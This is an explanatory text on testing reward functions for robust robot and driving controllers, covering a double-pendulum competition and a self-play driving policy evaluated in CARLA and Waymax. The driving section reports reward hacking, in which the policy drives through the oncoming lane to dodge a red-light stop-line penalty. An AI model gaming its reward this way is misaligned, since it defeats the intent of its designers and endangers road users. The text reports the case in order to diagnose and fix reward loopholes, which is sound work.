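Reward weights can have unexpected effects, so designers have to test each reward under the changes the controller will face. They also have to be able to tell from the tests whether the reward or something else caused any failure.

### Choosing the shifts and the score

The designer first lists the shifts to test, before seeing any results. An entry such as "bad weather" is too vague to test. Chen and colleagues specify what changes, how far it departs from normal and how it varies during an episode. They also record the random seed so that others can repeat the test.

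The apparent size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on performance. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-guided robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its normal level. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

Every policy needs a score that doesn't depend on its own training reward. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the return by ten without improving the behaviour. Even with the same reward, a policy trained with less variation can earn a higher return because its task is easier, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025). *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha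 and colleagues, 2024) proposes repeatable tests for real humanoid robots that measure how well a controller follows commands, recovers from disturbances and saves energy.

An outside score can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared benchmark scores with researchers' judgments of whether a robot on video had completed its task. The correlation was 0.78 for one set of robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for humanoids. Success in the care and humanoid tasks depended on things that are hard to judge on video, such as contact force or forward speed. A designer should measure such quantities directly and watch the videos as well.

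The return under the training reward is still worth recording. Knox and colleagues found that only three of the eight driving papers they examined closely for shaping reported it. Without it, readers can't tell whether a car crashed because the reward favoured crashing or because the learning algorithm failed to maximise the reward.

### Comparing two rewards

To measure the effect of a reward term, the designer changes only that term and keeps the algorithm, the environments and the amount of training fixed. Small differences in software can spoil the comparison, so *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* runs competing methods on shared code, including the same rule for breaking ties. Fixed settings can still favour one reward. For example, the ranking of Jaeger and colleagues' two driving rewards reversed at a larger batch size. If there is enough computing time, it's worth repeating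 the comparison with a second group of settings.

Each reward also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because luck affects what a policy learns. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval extended on either side of the average score by about 90% of that average with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five.

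Suppose one reward leads to an average score of 60 and another to 70. With three seeds and typical variation, each average is uncertain by about 25 points, so the difference is almost no evidence that the second reward is better. Ten seeds reduced the uncertainty to about 5% on the easiest tasks, which would be enough to distinguish these two rewards, but only to about 30% on the hardest. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the uncertainty interval widened when Tomilin and colleagues added 17 more, so three similar results are weak evidence that a reward works reliably.

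The results should include performance with and without the shift, because a controller can do well in one condition and poorly in the other. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a walking humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores survived only about a quarter of the time when commands arrived late.

A plot of performance against the size of the shift is more useful than an average. Suppose one controller always succeeds with delays of up to 20 milliseconds and always fails with longer ones, while another succeeds half the time at every delay. Tested at delays spread evenly from 0 to 40 milliseconds, both succeed about 50% of the time. An engineer who can keep delays below 15 milliseconds should choose the first controller, but couldn't tell that from the averages.

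### Scoring a double pendulum

*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 competition that measured performance and robustness separately. A controller had to swing a hanging double pendulum (two rigid links joined end to end) upright and balance it there. The main motor was at the shoulder in the pendubot version and at the elbow in the acrobot version.

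The performance score came from one simulated run without disturbances:

performance = success × [1 − (1/5) × Σ tanh(w × c)]

Success is either 1 or 0. The sum covers five measurements c, each with a weight w to put them on a common scale. Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so no single measurement can lower the score by more than 0.2.

One entry was a policy trained with SAC, from *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic* (Faust, Maraqten and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the formula applied to their pendubot policy and to TVLQR, a classical controller that follows a planned trajectory.

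| Measurement | Learned policy | Points lost | TVLQR | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up time | 1.18 s | 0.037 | 4.13 s | 0.114 |
| Energy | 7.76 J | 0.077 | 9.54 J | 0.092 |
| Torque | 2.37 | 0.071 | 1.26 | 0.039 |
| Abruptness of torque | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Joint speed | 68 | 0.098 | 211 | 0.186 |
| **Performance score** | **0.634** | | **0.526** | |

The learned policy scored higher mainly because it swung up faster and kept joint speeds lower, although it used more torque and changed it more abruptly. Even with a measure separate from the reward, the ranking depends on how someone chose to weight these criteria, so a designer who cared mostly about motor wear might prefer TVLQR.

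The robustness score was the average success rate under six kinds of perturbation, also in simulation:

- Model errors: the organisers changed the pendulum's physical parameters one at a time, while the controller kept the original values.
- Measurement noise: they added random errors to the measured velocities.
- Torque noise: they added random errors to the motor's torque.
- Slow motor response: the torque moved only part of the way to its commanded value at each step. If it moves halfway, a command of 1 produces 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.
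- Delay: all measurements arrived late.
- Random pushes: random bursts of extra torque disturbed the pendulum.

The tests covered 50 random sequences of pushes and 21 levels of every other perturbation. Faust and colleagues' policy succeeded in 92% of the tests with model errors, 100% with each kind of noise and with slow motors, 81% with delay and 70% with pushes. Averaging these rates gives a robustness score of 0.905, compared with 0.76 for TVLQR.

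A success rate of 81% means that the policy succeeded at 17 of the 21 delays. If it failed at the four longest, doubling the range of delays would have lowered the success rate to about 43% for the same policy. Robustness scores are therefore comparable only between controllers that were given the same tests.

### From bonuses to penalties

Competition scores arrive only at the end of a run, so Faust and colleagues wrote rewards that gave feedback at every step. Their first one consisted of bonuses:

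R₁ = [1/(2d + 1) − 1/5] + f × b

Here d is the distance between the pendulum's tip and its target, from 0 when the pendulum is upright to 2 when it hangs straight down. The bonus b increases as speed and torque decrease, and reaches 1 when the pendulum is still and the motor is off.

A pendulum that hangs motionless would therefore earn the whole bonus b, so Faust and colleagues added the factor f, which cuts the bonus to about 0.12 for a motionless pendulum far from the target. Balancing upright earns 1.8 per step. The policy learned an efficient swing-up in a single movement, but it never learned to swing back first to build momentum, and robustness was very difficult to achieve.

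They replaced this reward with penalties:

R₂ = −0.05 × [(q₁ − π)² + q₂²] − effort

The angles q₁ and q₂ describe the shoulder and elbow. The effort term penalises speed, torque, power and changes in torque. The reward is 0 when the pendulum is upright and motionless, and negative in every other state.

Faust and colleagues report better performance and higher robustness with R₂. They explain that the first successful swing-up under R₁ suddenly raises the estimated value of every state that led to it, and that the policy often got worse afterwards. With R₂, balancing adds nothing to the return, so the estimates change less abruptly.

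This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove that penalties are better than bonuses, because the two rewards also measure distance and weight effort differently. A cleaner test would subtract 1.8 from R₁ at every step, which would make the reward 0 for balancing and negative for everything else. If every training episode lasts the full 250 steps, this lowers every undiscounted return by 450 points, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Any improvement in robustness would then come from the change of sign.

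Besides changing the reward, the team gave the policy its last 12 velocity measurements, because a single measurement of position and speed isn't enough to determine how heavy the links are. They also trained it in several environments, each with a different kind of disturbance, and fitted the simulator to recordings of the real pendulum. Without the velocity history, SAC couldn't learn to swing up and balance the pendulum in these environments.

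Some of the robustness results have explanations other than the reward. The perfect result with noisy measurements came from averaging ten readings for each command, which cuts random errors by a factor of about 3.2. The policies already handled torque noise and slow motors perfectly before the team added the motion history. The new reward may have helped with the remaining changes, which were model errors, delay and pushes, but the motion history and varied training may also have helped. The success rate was lowest with pushes, which the team had left out of training because they made learning too hard.

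Testing each of the two rewards with and without motion history, and with and without varied training, would require eight combinations, or 40 training runs with five seeds per combination. The team's runs each took less than three hours on one graphics card, so the whole experiment would take about five days on one card.

Other entries in the competition also suggest that the sign of the reward doesn't determine robustness. Two teams used only penalties, and their pendubot controllers scored 0.91 and 0.61 for robustness. In *AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic*, Calì, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024) mixed penalties with bonuses for height and for keeping the links aligned, and scored 0.80.

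### What the default environment hid

When Faust and colleagues optimised only for the default environment, their performance score rose from 0.634 to 0.683. They describe such high scores as overfitting and conclude that performance trades off against robustness. But they don't report a robustness score for this policy, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

Part of the gain could also be luck. In *Finetuning Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Evolutionary Strategies* (Calì, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2025), five pendubot policies trained with SAC had an average performance score of 0.521, with a standard deviation of 0.024. The best SAC policy the team reported scored 0.567. If Faust and colleagues' training varied by a similar amount, their gain of 0.049 is about two standard deviations.

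The final competition results are consistent with a trade-off between performance and robustness. Wiebe and colleagues list the team's pendubot entry with a performance score of 0.68, about 0.05 higher than in the team's own paper, and a robustness score of 0.77, about 0.13 lower. The competition report doesn't explain what changed between the two versions.

A controller's performance score can improve with little loss of robustness. After training with SAC, Calì and colleagues made small random changes to their pendubot policy and kept those that improved the competition's performance score. They added noise to the actions during this search to avoid fragile solutions. The performance score rose from 0.567 to 0.596, while robustness fell only from 0.800 to 0.796.

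### On the real pendulum

The four finalists then ran their controllers on a real pendulum while random torques disturbed it at unknown times. Each controller had ten attempts on each version of the pendulum.

| Controller | Simulated robustness, pendubot | Real swing-ups, pendubot | Simulated robustness, acrobot | Real swing-ups, acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-EAPO, a variant of PPO with an entropy bonus | 0.91 | 10 of 10 | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
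| MC-PILCO, which learns a model of the pendulum | 0.61 | 10 of 10 | 0.24 | 10 of 10 |
| Faust and colleagues | 0.77 | 7 of 10 | 0.75 | 1 of 10 |
| Calì and colleagues | 0.79 | 2 of 10 | 0.69 | 0 of 10 |

MC-PILCO was the least robust controller in simulation, which *Learning control of underactuated double pendulum with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes to training data without parameter changes or delays. It succeeded every time on the real pendulum, but its team had retrained it on data from that machine, so its success shows the value of retraining rather than the robustness of a fixed policy.

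Faust and colleagues' controller had the highest simulated robustness on the acrobot but succeeded in only one of ten attempts on the real system. One likely reason is that the team had spent most of their time on the pendubot. Another is that the robustness tests introduced one kind of perturbation at a time, whereas a real pendulum has friction, delay, noise and model errors all at once. Chen and colleagues found that combined shifts did more harm than any single one.

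Calì and colleagues' first policy had also failed on the real pendubot. After they retrained it with varied physics and noise, it succeeded in 80% of attempts without pushes and in 30% to 80% with pushes. They couldn't attend the final to adjust it to the machine there, which probably made their result worse.

Ten attempts are enough to distinguish a controller that succeeds once from one that succeeds every time, but not to measure a success rate precisely. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

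For the next competition, the organisers broadened the task and asked for a controller that could bring the pendulum upright from any starting state (Burchard and Stark, 2025, *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem*).

### A policy from Tartu in unfamiliar towns

A designer can't tell from a low score what to change. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* shows how much more the designer can learn from the recordings. To try to reproduce Gigaflow's results, the researchers trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then tested them in CARLA's towns with the reward weights at the top of their training ranges. On one standard set of routes, their policy with a Transformer network had a driving score of 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

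The policy often broke the rules at red lights. The researchers watched 110 of these violations, and in about 84% of them the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. CARLA counted these as violations because the car hadn't fully entered the intersection when the light changed, but the training reward penalised a car only for touching the line on red.

The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop line covered only the lane that enters the intersection, so the policy drove around it through the oncoming lane. At the highest weights, crossing the line on red loses 1 point, while driving against the lane's direction for one second loses about 0.25. Waiting has no direct penalty, but it delays the 0.25-point reward for each waypoint. A short detour therefore scores higher than waiting if the delay would reduce the value of later rewards by more than the detour's penalty.

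A designer who saw only the total might have raised the red-light penalty. That would have fixed neither problem, because the cars in the larger group had crossed the line legally and those in the smaller group never touched it. The researchers suggest also penalizing cars for driving through the intersection on red, which would apply even after a detour. A loophole doesn't always lead to reward hacking, though. Gigaflow's lights and penalty seem to work in much the same way, but Gigaflow had very few red-light violations.

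The reward had no penalty for driving past a stop or yield sign. The researchers left it out because the map of Tartu doesn't distinguish the two, and yield signs are much more common there. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

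The researchers also checked whether the policy used the stop lines. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, then repeated them with the line hidden from the policy. Hiding the line changed which car gave way in only one encounter. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding an input is an easy test that designers could use more often, since it can show that a policy ignores that input even when its driving looks sensible.

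### Too little variation or too little skill

Some failures had little to do with the reward. During training, the researchers multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. Rewriting the steering reward would not have addressed the cause.

The policy also got stuck while overtaking when another car approached, because both braked and neither gave way. The researchers conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating, which is a familiar weakness of self-play. The policy stopped partway through tight turns that it had room to complete, possibly because it hadn't trained on CARLA's maps.

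In 45% of the 56 failures the researchers examined in Waymax, the car hit the edge of the road or left too little room when passing another vehicle. The reward already penalised collisions and leaving the road, and data from training suggest that a higher penalty wouldn't help. Cars with a very low weight on the off-road penalty hit the road's edge more often, but all cars with weights above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, avoided it about equally well. The policy probably lacked the skill to drive more precisely.

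The researchers propose longer training and larger networks, since their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. But network size had made little difference in preliminary experiments. A graded penalty near the road's edge, like the one Hao used for a robot arm, might also help.

In another 20% of the Waymax failures, a vehicle appeared directly in front of the car or inside it. These are faults in the test that no reward could have prevented.

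### From symptom to cause

These cases suggest first comparing the evaluator's rule with the rule in the reward. If the two agree, the designer then uses the written reward to score both the failed episode and a version of it in which the policy behaves correctly. This second check extends Knox and colleagues' check for loopholes to any kind of failure.

If the failed episode scores at least as high as a successful one, the reward is at fault. The designer then checks whether any term measures the outcome that went wrong. The reward had a term for the red light, but the policy could avoid it. It had no term for the stop sign, and driving on earned the next waypoint's reward sooner.

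If the correct episode scores higher, the reward ranks this case properly, and the policy failed to learn or apply the right behaviour. Running the policy in a similar situation in the training environment helps to tell these causes apart. If it succeeds there, its training probably included too little variation, but if it fails there too, it has not learned the behaviour.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try first |
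|---|---|---|
| The evaluator counts an offence that the reward's rule allows | Mismatched measure | Use the same definition in both and count again |
| The failed episode scores at least as high as a correct one, although a term covers the outcome | Wrong reward | Penalise the outcome itself, so that a detour can't avoid the penalty |
| The failed episode scores at least as high, and no term covers the outcome | Missing term | Add a term, or use human data if the outcome is hard to define |
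| A correct episode scores higher, and the policy succeeds in training but fails after the shift | Too little variation | Vary the property that changed |
| After the shift, the policy skilfully pursues a different goal | Too little variation (goal misgeneralisation) | Add training cases in which the two goals require different behaviour |
| A correct episode scores higher, but the policy fails in training too | Lack of skill | Train for longer or change the learning settings, and leave the task reward alone |

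Some missing terms are hard to add. A program can easily detect whether a car stopped at a sign, but the Tartu researchers haven't found a general way to decide whether it gave way properly. For behaviour like this, they suggest combining self-play with human driving data.

A robot may stand still because that behaviour scores highest, or because training settled on it before finding a better one. Comparing the reward for a successful run with the reward for standing still distinguishes these cases. For example, under R₁ without the factor f, a pendulum earns 1 point per step for hanging motionless and 1.8 for balancing upright. Over a 250-step training episode, a policy that swings up in 60 steps and then balances earns at least 342 points, compared with 250 for hanging still. A policy that never moved under that reward would therefore have failed to learn a higher-scoring behaviour.
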